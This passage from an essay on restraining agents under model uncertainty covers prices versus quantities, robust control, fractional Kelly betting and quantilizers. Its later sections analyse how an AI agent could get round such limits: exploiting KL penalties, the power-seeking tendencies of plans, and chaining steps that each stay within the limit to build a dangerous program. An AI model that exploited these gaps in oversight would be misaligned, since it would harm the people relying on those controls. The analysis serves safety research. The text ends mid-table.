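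A designer can produce this scaled response without seeing the agent's estimates by making the penalty per unit rise with the level of activity. If R is 1, the penalty per unit should rise at the rate h, so that the agent always pays the marginal harm it causes. Kaplow (2010) argues for such a tax on carbon in *Taxes, Permits, and Climate Change*, because the expected marginal damage rises with emissions. Kennedy, Laplante and Whittington (2010) explain in *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control under Asymmetric Information* that with a single firm whose estimates are correct, this tax gives the ideal result whatever the firm's costs. With several firms, large polluters pay more than small ones for their last unit, which raises the total cost of cutting emissions.

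If R is below 1, the penalty should rise faster than the harm, at the rate (k + h)/R − k. In the factory example, this rate is 0.25 for perfect estimates and 1.5 when R is 0.5. As R approaches zero, the penalty becomes infinitely steep and the agent stays at one level, so a fixed quantity is the right choice when the estimates contain no information.

The designer will usually have to guess R. If the guess is G, the advantage of the scaled response over a fixed quantity is proportional to G(2R − G), so the scaled response does worse once G is more than twice the true R. The same factor of two appears in Kelly betting. The table shows the average gain or loss in the factory example with h = ¼, compared with fixing emissions at 8.

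| Size of error in the estimate | R | Flat penalty | Scaled, with R assumed to be 0.8 | Scaled, with the correct R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | +1.5 | +1.5 | +1.6 |
| 1 | 0.8 | +0.9 | +1.3 | +1.3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −1.0 | +0.5 | +0.8 |
| 4 | 0.2 | −8.5 | −2.6 | +0.3 |
| 6 | 0.1 | −21.0 | −7.7 | +0.2 |

Knowing R adds at most 1.6 to a base of 40 here, while a wrong guess can lose much more. A designer who relies on an overconfident agent's stated uncertainty will guess too high. In this model, the case for a fixed quantity depends entirely on the designer not knowing R, and R is as hard to measure here as in betting.

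A regulator may prefer a limit even when free to use any schedule of prices. Kang (2026), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, a paper that shares Weitzman's title, considers a regulator who knows how much people want a good and the average harm per unit, but not whether the people who want it most do more harm than others. To get the best worst-case result, the regulator sets a ceiling on each person's consumption if the good is harmful and a minimum if it is beneficial. In Kang's vaccination example, a subsidy that leaves some people unvaccinated may miss those whose vaccination would protect others most, whereas a mandate covers them. If the regulator knows that the people who most want the good also bring the largest benefit to others, a uniform subsidy is best.

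In the worst case for a harmful good, the people who want to consume the most also do the most damage per unit, which resembles an overconfident model. But planning for the worst case does not always favour limits. In *Robust Procurement* (2025), a regulator who buys from a monopolist and is unsure of demand gets the same best guaranteed result whether the regulator controls the price or the quantity.

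### A ceiling is not a fixed quantity

Weitzman's quantity is an order to produce a set amount, while most limits on agents are ceilings, which allow the agent to do less. This freedom helps when a low estimate contains real information. Suppose the factory pays no penalty and may emit up to 8 units, and its estimates are off by 2. When it correctly estimates that emissions are worth little, it sometimes emits only 6 units, which raises its average net benefit from 40 to 40.4.

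The freedom does harm when low estimates are mostly noise. If the estimates are off by 6, the factory sometimes emits only 2 units when it should emit more, and the average falls to about 35.8, still much better than the 19 it gets under the flat penalty. A ceiling protects only against estimates that are too high. For many agents this is enough, because an agent that wrongly does nothing loses only the benefit of acting, while one that does far too much can lose many times that benefit. It is not enough where inaction is dangerous, such as when a controller fails to open a safety valve.

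### Combining a penalty with a ceiling

*Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty* (Roberts and Spence, 1976) proposed combining a fixed limit with a fixed penalty. The regulator issues a fixed number of pollution licences, which firms can trade. A firm that emits more than its licences allow pays a high price for each extra unit, and a firm that emits less receives a lower price for each unit it saves. If the two prices are equal, the scheme is an ordinary tax. If the price for extra units is too high for any firm to pay and the other price is zero, the scheme is a fixed limit. *A Safety Valve for Emissions Trading* (Stranlund, 2009) explains that the best combined scheme can't be worse than the best tax or the best fixed limit, because both are special cases of it.

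In the factory example with h = ¼ and perfect estimates, the regulator could issue 8 licences and set the prices at 1.6 and 2.4. The factory would then emit the ideal amount in each case, 6.4 units when emissions are worth little to it and 9.6 when they are worth more. Two prices can match the ideal exactly here only because there are two possible values. With more values, they give an approximation. To calculate the best prices, the regulator generally needs to know how costs vary among the actual firms, and Kennedy and colleagues regard this requirement as the scheme's main drawback.

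Stranlund analyses a simpler mixture, in which firms can exceed their permits by paying a fixed price, known as a safety valve. The regulator should issue fewer permits than under a pure limit and, if marginal harm is rising, set the price higher than the best pure tax. The regulator can then choose the number of permits to suit cases where cutting emissions is cheap and the safety-valve price to suit cases where it is expensive, because those are the cases in which each takes effect.

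A safety valve lets a firm pay to exceed the limit, on the assumption that a firm willing to pay has a good reason. But an agent with a faulty model will also pay when it has no good reason. Suppose the factory's estimates are correct 95% of the time, but in the other 5% of cases a fault sets its estimate of the value of the first unit of emissions to 50, when the true value still averages 10.

| Rule (with h = ¼) | Emissions when the model is broken | Average net benefit over all cases |
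|---|---|---|
| Fixed quantity of 8 | 8 | 40.0 |
| Flat penalty of 2 | 48 | −8.6 |
| 8 licences, prices of 1.6 and 2.4 | 47.6 | −7.5 |
| Penalty equal to the marginal harm | 40 | 9.5 |
| 8 licences, the same prices and a ceiling of 10 | 10 | 41.4 |

Penalizing the agent for exactly the harm it does is not enough, because when its model is wrong, the agent weighs a correct penalty against an imaginary benefit. The flat penalty does worse than the fixed quantity if the model breaks more than about once in 670 decisions. The ceiling of 10 has no effect while the model works, because the factory would never choose more than 9.6 anyway. The combined rule therefore keeps nearly all the benefit of the two prices and limits the damage when the model breaks. As with a cap on bets, the designer can set this ceiling from a rough idea of the largest action that could be justified.

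Climate economists arrived at a similar design for a different reason. Environmental groups worried that a safety valve would let firms emit without limit. *Balancing Cost and Emissions Certainty* (Murray, Newell and Pizer, 2008) proposed an allowance reserve, which sells a fixed number of extra permits at a set price. Firms can then exceed the basic limit when cutting emissions is unexpectedly expensive, but once the reserve is empty they cannot buy more extra permits at any price.

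## Robust control and the kinds of caution it produces

In robust control, the designer describes how the model might be wrong and calculates the form of the restraint from that description, whereas a regulator who sets a ceiling or a tax chooses the form directly. Engineers developed the method for controllers that had to keep working even if a machine behaved differently from its equations, and economists later applied it to investors and central banks. Depending on the kind of error the designer assumes, the result may be scaled-down actions, a rule against small bets, or a fixed ceiling. If the system runs out of control when left alone, the method can lead to stronger action.

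### Choosing by the worst model in a set

Suppose one urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. A player names a colour, draws a ball from either urn, and wins $100 if the ball is that colour. Many people would rather draw from the first urn, whichever colour they name. Daniel Ellsberg argued in 1961 that no single set of probabilities can explain this, because red and black would each have to be less than 50% likely in the second urn.

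In 1989 Gilboa and Schmeidler published a formal theory of such choices. Their decision maker considers a whole set C of probability distributions, the ambiguity set. She rates each action a by its lowest expected utility over the set, and takes the action with the highest rating:

max over a of [ min over p in C of Eₚ u(a) ].

Economists call this rule maxmin expected utility. Suppose the player thinks that between 30% and 70% of the balls in the second urn are red, and she values every dollar equally. A bet on red or black is then worth $30 to her with the second urn and $50 with the first.

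Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences meet five conditions acts as if she followed this rule, for some utility function and some ambiguity set. Most of the conditions are standard in theories of rational choice, such as being able to rank any two actions. The distinctive one, uncertainty aversion, is that if she likes two actions equally, she likes a mixture of them at least as much. For example, the player could toss a fair coin to decide which colour to name. She would then have a 50% chance of winning from the second urn whatever it contained, so the bet would be worth $50 instead of $30.

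### An adversary with a price or a budget

The theorem establishes that an ambiguity set exists but not how to choose one. Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, build the set around a single model p. They imagine an adversary who replaces p with another distribution q to make the agent's action turn out badly. The KL divergence of q from p, which they call relative entropy, measures how much q differs from p. They restrain the adversary in one of two ways.

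- In the penalty version, the adversary may choose any q but pays a price ξ per unit of divergence. The agent maximizes the minimum over q of E_q[U] + ξ·KL(q‖p).
- In the limited version, the adversary pays nothing but must keep the divergence within a budget η. The agent maximizes the minimum of E_q[U] over all q with KL(q‖p) ≤ η, which is maxmin choice with this collection of models as the ambiguity set.

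A suitable penalty leads to the same decision as a given budget, much as a pollution tax can match a pollution limit. But Pathak (2002), in *Notes on Robust Portfolio Choice*, stresses that the two versions agree only at the optimum, and that no single penalty reproduces a given budget across all the agent's choices.

When the adversary is penalized for changing the probabilities, it multiplies each outcome's probability by a factor proportional to exp(−U/ξ), so bad outcomes become more likely. Hansen and Sargent's online textbook chapter *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* shows that the agent then values an action at −ξ ln Eₚ[exp(−U/ξ)]. Suppose a plan is worth 10 if one theory is right and 0 if another is, and the agent thinks the two equally likely. With ξ = 10, the adversary raises the probability of the bad case to 73%, and the agent values the plan at 3.8 instead of 5. If the plan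 is ten times as large, the adversary makes the bad case almost certain, and the agent values the plan at 6.9 instead of 50.

Under this formula, a possible loss can rule out an action regardless of the predicted gain. If the model gives probability p to a loss of B, the action's value is at most ξ ln(1/p) − B. With ξ = 10, the agent refuses any action that carries a 1% chance of losing more than 46. An overconfident model weakens this protection by understating the chance of a loss. If the model puts the same danger at one in a million, the agent accepts a possible loss of up to 138 when the predicted gain is large enough. If the model gives the danger zero probability, the protection disappears, because the adversary can't raise a probability of zero.

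### How the kind of doubt decides the form of caution

Consider a Kelly investor, whose utility is the logarithm of her wealth. She can hold cash or a share. The share's estimated excess return, its average return above the interest rate, is m per year, and the variance of its return is σ². If she keeps a fraction x of her wealth in the share and prices move smoothly, her wealth outgrows cash at the rate

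mx − ½σ²x².

This is highest at the Kelly stake, x = m/σ². If the excess return is 4% and the volatility is 20%, she should put all her wealth in the share.

Now let an adversary lower the average return from m to m − k, at a price. For normally distributed returns, the divergence over one year is k²/(2σ²). Writing θ for 1/ξ, the adversary chooses k to minimize

(m − k)x − ½σ²x² + k²/(2θσ²).

The best choice is k = θσ²x. The adversary distorts the return more when the investor holds more, because each point of lost return then does more damage. Substituting this k leaves her with

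mx − ½(1 + θ)σ²x²,

which is highest at

x = m/((1 + θ)σ²).

This is fractional Kelly with fraction 1/(1 + θ), so θ = 1 gives half Kelly. A bettor can also reach this rule by shrinking noisy estimates, but here it comes from distrust of the model, without any measurement of past errors.

Pascal Maenhout published a more general version of this rule in 2004, with the investor's risk aversion in place of the 1. To keep the formula simple for investors without logarithmic utility, Maenhout let the penalty on the adversary vary with the investor's expected utility. Pathak objected that this change broke the rule's link to Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory, which had been the reason for using it. Balter, Maenhout and Xing later offered a justification in *Model Ambiguity versus Model Misspecification in Dynamic Portfolio Choice and Asset Pricing* (2023). They start from a limit on the adversary instead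 of a penalty, and find that the implied penalty varies with wealth in the way Maenhout had assumed. The dispute doesn't affect the logarithmic investor, for whom a constant penalty already gives the simple formula.

Suppose instead that the adversary has a budget. The investor believes that the true average return is within ε of her estimate but has no view on where. If she buys the share, the worst case is m − ε. If she sells it short, the worst case is m + ε, because she then loses when the price rises. For positive m, the best exposure is therefore

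x = max(m − ε, 0)/σ².

A divergence budget of η per year corresponds to ε = σ√(2η). Pathak derives the rule in this form but without the cut-off at zero. Balter and colleagues find that the investor holds no shares once the budget reaches m²/(2σ²), where ε equals m.

This type of doubt has the same effect as a flat penalty of ε per unit of exposure, which blocks small bets and barely reduces large ones. It could help explain why many households own no shares. In 1992 James Dow and Sérgio Werlang showed that an investor who doubts her probabilities may neither buy nor short an asset over a range of prices. *Optimal Investment and Equilibrium Pricing under Ambiguity* (2022) also finds such a range and likens it to the gap between a dealer's buying and selling prices.

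Doubt about the average return doesn't produce a fixed ceiling in either version. Doubt about sudden losses can. Suppose the share could lose up to a fraction L of its value before the investor has time to sell, and she can't put any useful bound on the probability. A crash then costs her up to xL of her wealth. If she wants to keep that loss within a fraction d, she must hold

x ≤ d/L.

With d = 10% and L = 25% (slightly more than the Dow fell on its worst day in October 1987), she can put at most 40% of her wealth in the share. The formula does not include the estimate m, so no forecast can raise this limit.

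The investor has to supply the tolerance d. If she maximized her worst-case growth, she would hold nothing, because in the worst model the crash happens at once. The ceiling also limits only the loss from a single crash. If she rebuilds her position to 40% after one crash and a second follows, she loses 19% in total. L, and therefore the ceiling, depends on what she holds. For a share that could become worthless, L is 100% and the ceiling is 10%. For a short position in a share whose price could triple overnight, L is 200% and the ceiling is 5%.

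If she can bound the probability of a crash, her caution takes a different form. Suppose crashes of 25% happen at most once in 25 years on average, and m is the average excess return apart from crashes. The worst case then adds 0.04 ln(1 − 0.25x) to her growth rate. With m = 4%, the best exposure falls from 100% to 70%, about as much as if she allowed for a one-point error in m. With m = 40%, it falls from 1,000% to 384%, and a single crash would cost her 96% of her wealth. With logarithmic utility, she will never risk losing everything, but she will risk losing almost everything if m is high enough.

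*Lévy-stable scaling of risk and performance functionals* (Vlasiuk, 2025) proposes a related ceiling for Kelly investors in markets where extreme price moves are common. The ceiling on exposure is 1 divided by the value at risk, which is the loss that the investor has only a small, chosen probability of exceeding. This is d/L with d = 100% and an estimated L, so it is higher than the investor's own ceiling and changes with the model. If the value at risk is 5%, she may hold 20 times her wealth in shares, and a 6% fall would then leave her in debt.

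The table compares the rules at a volatility of 20%. The column for the adversary with a budget uses η = 0.005 per year, which corresponds to ε = 2%.

| Estimated excess return | Full Kelly | Adversary with a price (θ = 1) | Adversary with a budget (ε = 2%) | Crash ceiling (d = 10%, L = 25%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25% | 12.5% | 0 | 25% |
| 2% | 50% | 25% | 0 | 40% |
| 4% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 40% |
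| 8% | 200% | 100% | 150% | 40% |
| 40% | 1,000% | 500% | 950% | 40% |

At an estimate of 4%, the three forms of caution give almost the same exposure, so someone who saw only that decision could not tell which doubt the investor had. At 40%, the exposures differ by a factor of more than 20.

### Robust rules and a wildly overconfident estimate

Suppose the true excess return is 4% but a faulty model gives 40%. The adversary with a price still only halves the exposure, and the adversary with a budget reduces it by a twentieth. The next table shows the effect on the investor's typical wealth over a year, compared with holding cash. It also shows the effect of a model that has the right return but gives a volatility of 10% when the true figure is 20%.

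| Rule | Exposure, return overstated | Change in wealth | Exposure, volatility understated | Change in wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Kelly | 1,000% | −80% | 400% | −15% |
| Adversary with a price (θ = 1) | 500% | −26% | 200% | 0 |
| Adversary with a budget (η = 0.005) | 950% | −76% | 300% | −6% |
| Crash ceiling | 40% | +1.3% | 40% | +1.3% |

The designer could make either adversary stronger. To keep her wealth growing despite the tenfold error in the return, the investor needs θ above 4, which means betting less than a fifth of the Kelly stake every time. Against the adversary with a budget, she needs ε above 32 percentage points, and she would then ignore every opportunity with an estimated return below that.

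Understating volatility also shrinks the ambiguity set, because KL divergence measures departures relative to the model's own uncertainty. If the model's volatility is half the true value, a budget of 0.005 allows an error of one point in the average return instead of two. A designer can avoid this by fixing ε directly, but the investor would still divide by a variance that is four times too small.

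Hansen and Sargent recommend inspecting the worst-case beliefs that a robust calculation produces, which is a useful check here. When θ is 1 and the estimated excess return is 4%, the investor acts as if it were 2%, which is sensibly cautious. When the estimate is 40%, she acts as if it were 20%, far more than any ordinary share can be expected to earn. Anyone who looked at that 20% would see that the rule was not protecting her.

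### Objections to planning for the worst case

The size of the ambiguity set determines how cautious the agent is, and someone has to choose it. In a two-period example from Balter and colleagues, a moderately risk-averse investor puts about 95% of her wealth in shares if she trusts the model. A divergence budget of 0.01 reduces this to about 70%, and a budget of 0.04 to about 55%. By the same calculation, she would hold no shares at a budget of about 0.17.

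Balter and colleagues suggest setting the budget according to how easily a statistician could tell the rival models apart. With 50 years of returns and a volatility of 20%, a statistician deciding whether the excess return was 4% or 2% would be wrong about 36% of the time. With a century of data, the error rate would still be 31%. An ambiguity set with ε = 2% is therefore modest. But a designer who included every model that a statistician would confuse with the estimate at least 10% of the time would need ε = 7.2%, and an investor with an estimate of 4% would then hold no shares. An error rate is easier to judge than the size of the set, but the designer still has to choose one.

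A set of models built this way also leaves out gross mistakes on purpose. Four years of returns are enough to tell an excess return of 40% from one of 4% with an error rate below 4%, so the set would normally exclude either value if the estimate were the other. Leaving out such mistakes makes sense for an agent that has tested its model against plenty of relevant data. A program with a corrupted data feed, or a forecaster whose good record came from searching through old data, has not passed such a test.

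Critics also find the approach too pessimistic. Pathak asks why a decision maker who knows her reference model well enough to measure distances from it should act as if some worst case were true, and adds that the framework doesn't let her learn how unreliable the model is. Hansen and colleagues describe the adversary as a device for calculating how badly a decision could turn out, which doesn't require believing in the worst case. Hansen and Sargent also accept that attending only to bad outcomes can produce extreme policies that do poorly in normal conditions. The designer can balance performance in normal conditions against protection from bad outcomes by adjusting the penalty ξ. A higher ξ makes the agent rely more on its best guess and less on the worst case.

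Sims's *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty* (2001) raised a more basic objection, that maxmin choices can be inconsistent with any single set of beliefs. If an agent applies the rule to each decision separately, others may be able to sell it a series of bets that together guarantee it a loss. Suppose the player with the unknown urn owns two tickets for the same draw, one paying $100 on red and the other $100 on black. Together they guarantee her $100. But if she judges each ticket by itself, she values each at $30 and would sell the pair for $62.

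She can avoid this loss by applying the rule to everything she owns at once. Hansen and colleagues also prove that, under certain mathematical conditions, a robust plan is the best plan for an ordinary decision maker with one fixed, pessimistic set of beliefs. An agent that settles its whole plan in advance can therefore be consistent, but this isn't guaranteed for an agent that handles each request separately. Sims thinks maxmin is at best a shortcut that may suggest beliefs worth considering, and that its users should check whether those beliefs make sense.

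The truth may lie outside the set, which is the most relevant objection when the model may be wrong. In the continuous-time version, Hansen and colleagues allow the adversary to change the average direction of the process but not its volatility. Prices in the reference model move without jumps, so a sudden crash has zero probability in it and in every model the adversary may choose. Raising the budget makes the agent more pessimistic about average returns, but the probability of a crash stays at zero. The designer has to account for a crash separately, either by putting jumps in the reference model or by setting a ceiling such as d/L.

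Sims makes a similar complaint about robust monetary policy. The studies Sims reviewed guarded carefully against errors in the coefficients of simple linear models, but they assumed that inflation has no long-run effect on output that matters for policy, and they ignored the possibility of a deflationary spiral. Sims thought these questions were much more important than the coefficients, and feared that talk of robustness would draw attention away from them.

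In a 2023 journal article with the same title as their earlier chapter, Hansen and Sargent make some of these distinctions explicit. They separate doubt about which of several models is right from doubt about whether any of them is, and show how a decision maker can guard against both, with a separate penalty for each. This lets the designer describe more kinds of doubt, but only among departures that the chosen measure of distance allows.

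### When acting too little is the danger

All the investor's rules reduce her exposure because she can always hold safe cash. But even in finance, caution does not always reduce exposure. Xepapadeas and Vardas (2004), in *Uncertainty Aversion, Robust Control and Asset Holdings*, find that a robust investor may put more of her wealth in risky assets in total than an ordinary one. With two risky assets, she holds more of one and less of the other than the ordinary investor does. In their chapter, Hansen and Sargent warn against the "misplaced wisdom" that admitting uncertainty should make decisions more passive. They add that waiting to learn more can do so much harm that it is prudent to act now.

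The case for holding back is strong when a wrong action can do harm but the problem doesn't get worse by itself. Sims gives the example of a policymaker who wants to offset a disturbance y with a policy x whose effect per unit, a, is uncertain. To minimize the expected value of (y − ax)², where a has mean ā and variance s², she should choose

x = āy/(ā² + s²).

This is the fully corrective policy y/ā, multiplied by ā²/(ā² + s²). If the standard deviation of the effect is half its mean, she should do 80% of what she would do if she were certain of it.

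A system that grows away from its target when left alone is different. Let x be the distance from the target, and suppose that

ẋ = 0.5x + u,

where ẋ is the rate at which x changes and u is the control. Without control, x doubles about every 1.4 units of time. The controller applies u = −0.8x, so ẋ = −0.3x, and the system returns to its target from any starting point.

Suppose a cautious designer halves the control, so that u = −0.4x and ẋ = 0.1x. The system then moves away from its target from every starting point except zero, though more slowly than it would without control. It stays stable only if the designer keeps more than 62.5% of the original control, because 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5, which is just enough to cancel the uncontrolled growth rate.

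Now suppose she keeps the formula but caps the size of u at 1. The cap takes effect only when x is more than 1.25 from the target. Between 1.25 and 2, the control is weaker than the formula prescribes but still stronger than the tendency to grow, so x returns to the target. At exactly 2, the two balance. Beyond 2, x grows without limit, even with the control at its maximum.

| Starting distance from the target | Full control | Halved control | Control capped at 1 |
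|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | returns | escapes | returns |
| 1.9 | returns | escapes | returns |
| 2.1 | returns | escapes | escapes |

The cap does better here than halving because it leaves small corrections intact, and small corrections are enough if they come early. But it fails when large corrections are needed. No formula that obeys the cap can bring the system back from beyond 2, because at that distance the system grows faster than 1 per unit of time, and the cap limits the control to 1. If a system grows at the rate a and the control can't exceed c, the controller can recover only from distances below c/a. Outside disturbances reduce that distance. A constant push of 0.2 away from the target lowers it from 2 to 1.6.

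A designer who applies robust control to this system will often make the control stronger. Suppose each unit of u might have anywhere from half to one and a half times its expected effect. In the worst case, u = −0.8x works like −0.4x, and the system escapes just as it did when she deliberately halved the control. To be safe across the whole range, she must use a factor above 1, such as u = −1.2x. Uncertainty about the control's effect calls for a stronger response here, rather than a weaker one as in Sims's example, because an uncorrected error keeps growing. But if the control acts only after a delay, a response that is too strong can make the system swing from side to side with increasing force.

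Central banks face a natural version of the cap because they can't cut interest rates much below zero. When inflation is near its target, a bank can respond to falling prices by lowering rates. Sims warned in 2001 that if a bank aims for too little inflation, a shock could push its rate close to zero, and control of the price level would then pass to the government's tax and spending decisions. A somewhat higher inflation target would leave the bank more room to cut rates before reaching that limit.

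## Quantilizers as a limit on departure from trusted behaviour

A bettor can cap her stake in money, and an engineer can cap the force a motor applies. A program that writes software, sends messages or manages a project is harder to cap, because its possible actions have no common unit of size. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer avoids the need for one by measuring how unusual an action is compared with the behaviour of people the designer trusts. The agent can be at most a set number of times as likely as those people to take any given action.

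### How a quantilizer chooses

The designer supplies a proxy score U, a base distribution γ and a fraction q between 0 and 1. The base probability γ(a) is the chance that the trusted people would take action a. The agent ranks all actions by estimated score and keeps the highest-ranked ones until their base probabilities add up to q. It then picks one of these at random, weighted by base probability. With q = 1, it imitates people and ignores the score. With q = 0.1, it imitates the best-scoring tenth of what people would do. As q approaches zero, it always takes the best-scoring action that people might take.

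MIRI gives the example of a system told to cure cancer, which could lower cancer rates by spreading some other fatal illness. A maximizer would do this if that plan scored highest, but a quantilizer would almost never do it, because people almost never would.

Each action that the agent keeps has its base probability divided by q, and every other action has probability zero. An action on the borderline gets only part of this share. If Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer takes action a, then for every action

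Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.

The density ratio Q(a)/γ(a) therefore never exceeds 1/q. Now suppose that each action has a hidden cost c(a), which the score leaves out and which can be any amount from zero upwards. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a)c(a).

The quantilizer's expected hidden harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, or 10 times for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01. This bound holds even if the designer doesn't know what the harm is or which actions cause it.

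This bound doesn't depend on the model's scores. An overconfident model can rank the wrong actions highest, but it can't raise the bound on any of them, however high it scores them. In this sense 1/q is a cap, like a maximum bet.

### Why no other rule scores higher with the same guarantee

Taylor also proved that the quantilizer has the highest expected score of any rule with this guarantee. Suppose some rule takes an action a* with probability above γ(a*)/q. The hidden cost could be 1/γ(a*) for that action and zero for all others. The base distribution's expected cost would then be 1 and the rule's would be above 1/q, which breaks the guarantee. So any rule with the guarantee must take each action a with probability at most γ(a)/q. A quantilizer gets the highest expected score within these limits by giving the highest-scoring action its maximum probability, then the next highest, and so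 on until the probabilities add up to 1.

The theorem assumes a single decision, a hidden cost that is never negative, and a designer who knows nothing about which actions incur that cost. If she knew that only actions that use the internet incurred it, she could restrict those and let the agent optimize freely among the rest.

This is a form of robust control in which the adversary chooses the hidden cost. If the designer knows only that the base distribution's average hidden cost is at most k, a quantilizer gives the best worst-case value of U − c, which is its average score minus k/q. An adversary that can put all the harm on one action leads to a ceiling, whereas the adversary with a KL budget in the investment example led to something like a flat penalty.

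The designer still has to choose q. Suppose people's actions have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. The top fraction q then has an average score of 1 − q/2, so the guarantee is

1 − q/2 − k/q,

which is highest at q = √(2k). If k is 0.005, the best q is 0.1 and the guarantee is 0.90, compared with 0.495 for imitating people. If the true k is ten times what she thought, the guarantee at q = 0.1 falls to 0.45, the same as for imitation. If it is a hundred times what she thought, the guarantee is −4.05, and imitation would have guaranteed 0. The cap ignores the agent's estimates, but the level of the cap depends on the designer's own estimate of how safe people's behaviour is.

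### Density ratios compared with KL divergence

AI developers more often restrain an agent by its KL divergence from the base distribution. KL divergence can stay low while one action becomes far more likely, because it averages the logarithm of the density ratio over the agent's actions. Suppose again that ordinary actions have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that a faulty model gives a score of 20 to one harmful action with a base probability of one in a million.

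If the agent's objective includes a penalty of β per nat of KL divergence (a nat is the unit when the logarithms are natural), its best policy weights each action by its base probability times exp(U/β). *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) gives this formula. With β = 1, the harmful action's weight is e²⁰ divided by a million, or about 485, while all the ordinary actions together have a weight of 1.7. The table compares this penalty with a quantilizer and with two KL limits, under which the agent maximizes its expected score.

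| Rule | Chance of the harmful action | Average score of the ordinary actions taken |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.0001% | 0.50 |
| KL penalty, price of 1 | 99.6% | 0.58 |
| KL limit of 1 nat | 9.4% | 0.55 |
| KL limit of 4.6 nats | 38% | 0.56 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 0.01% | 0.995 |

A limit of 1 nat allows at most a 9.5% chance of the harmful action, and the agent takes the action with nearly that probability because its score is so high. The action has become about 94,000 times more likely, but the natural logarithm of 94,000 is only 11.5, and this value has a weight of less than a tenth in the average.

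The quantilizer's KL divergence from the base is larger, at ln 100, or 4.6 nats. A KL limit of 4.6 nats allows a 38% chance of harm, nearly 4,000 times what the quantilizer allows. To hold the harmful action to 0.01% with a KL limit alone, the designer would have to set the limit at about 0.00036 nats, and the average score of ordinary actions could then rise only from 0.50 to about 0.51. The quantilizer can change common behaviour a great deal because its ceiling applies to each action separately.

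Some other measures of departure, such as total variation distance, work less well than KL divergence. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of actions. Under a limit of 10%, an agent could take a harmful action 10% of the time even if people never would. A limit on KL divergence would at least rule that action out, because its probability under the human policy is zero. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that under a total variation limit, only the highest-scoring actions become more likely.

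Adding a bonus for common actions to the score can fail too. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, warns that such a rule can cause unlimited losses if it settles on one action. Suppose there are a thousand equally common ordinary actions and the agent takes whichever action has the highest U(a) + ln γ(a). The harmful action gets 20 − 13.8 = 6.2 and the best ordinary action gets 1 − 6.9 = −5.9, so the agent takes the harmful action every time.

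A designer who knows that no real action deserves a score above 1 can repair the KL penalty by clipping the scores at 1. With β = 0.1, no action then becomes more than about 10 times as likely as under the base, and the average score is 0.90. A quantilizer, which limits the density ratio directly, does slightly better with the same maximum ratio, averaging 0.95, as the optimality theorem would lead us to expect. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), which studies how KL penalties fail when scoring errors can be extreme, also recommends bounded scores.

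### Whether the base distribution is safe

A quantilizer may still be dangerous if the behaviour it samples from is sometimes harmful. Suppose 1% of people's actions in some situation are harmful and also get the highest scores. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes a harmful action every time, even though it makes no action more than 100 times as likely as it is among people.

A uniform base, which gives all possible actions the same probability, would let the designer avoid relying on people, but equal probabilities have little to do with safety. With 1,000 possible actions and q = 0.01, the agent picks at random from the 10 highest-scoring actions, so a harmful action with the top score has a 10% chance of being chosen. An agent that lists its own options can raise that chance by including many variants of the same plan. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022)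 analyses several decision rules, including quantilizers with a uniform base, for a tendency to gain power. If most high-scoring plans involve gaining power, sampling evenly among them will usually select one that does.

Even human behaviour can be a poor base if people are exploiting the same score. Discussing Carey's essay *When to use quantilization*, a reader considered schools that pay teachers according to their pupils' test results. A school could hire at random from teachers above some threshold instead of hiring the one with the best results. This works if only a limited part of teachers' results comes from drilling pupils for the test. Carey replied that there would be no such limit if all the teachers exploited the test as far as they could, which they might.

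Harmless demonstrations are weak evidence about rare harms. If 1,000 demonstrations contain no harmful action, the designer can be 95% confident that the base rate is below about 0.3%. But at a base rate of 0.3%, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could have up to a 30% chance of causing harm. To lower that limit to one in 1,000, the designer would need about 300,000 harmless demonstrations, or some other reason to trust the people who supplied them.

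The agent usually has to learn the base distribution from examples, and the learned distribution may give harmful actions too much probability. Cohen and colleagues consider an ideal statistical learner that imitates people who would never do some harmful thing. In a situation unlike any in its data, the learner gives some probability to people switching to a new pattern of behaviour, and it gives more to patterns with short descriptions. A plan that maximizes a score can have a short description even if it is disastrous. If describing the new situation and the plan takes 20 bits, the learner gives the plan a probability of about 1/2²⁰, or one in a million, however careful the people were.

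Cohen and colleagues proved that an agent with a KL limit can exploit this, and they saw signs of the problem in a small experiment with a language model. The same reasoning applies to a quantilizer, because it caps the probability of each action at a multiple of the learner's estimate, not of the human's true probability. More data helps very slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

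Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic learner instead. It keeps every model of human behaviour that remains plausible and gives each action the lowest probability found in any of them. If one plausible model gives an action 5%, another 1% and another zero, the learner gives it zero. As long as the true model is among them, the learner never gives an action a higher probability than a human would, so a ceiling based on the learner is at least as strict as one based on people themselves. The learned probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks for help. These requests become rare over time. No one has a practical version for large language models yet, and Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend approximations where catastrophe is possible.

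### Many decisions in a row

The ceiling applies to each choice separately. If an agent quantilizes ten successive choices with q = 0.1, each step can be up to 10 times more likely than under the base, so the whole sequence can be up to 10¹⁰ times more likely. Suppose a disaster requires ten specific steps, each of which people take 10% of the time. People would cause it by chance once in ten billion attempts, but the agent could cause it every time without exceeding the ceiling at any step.

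In Taylor's example, a program buys or sells one share every minute. The base distribution is a coin toss, so neither choice can become more than twice as likely. But another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the result as software. The trading program could therefore write a dangerous program one bit at a time.

The agent could instead quantilize once, over whole plans. A ceiling of 10 then applies to the whole plan, but the agent gains much less. Suppose each step's score is spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the base distribution, and a plan's score is the average over its steps.

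| Rule | Average score, 10 steps | Average score, 1,000 steps | Largest density ratio, 10 steps |
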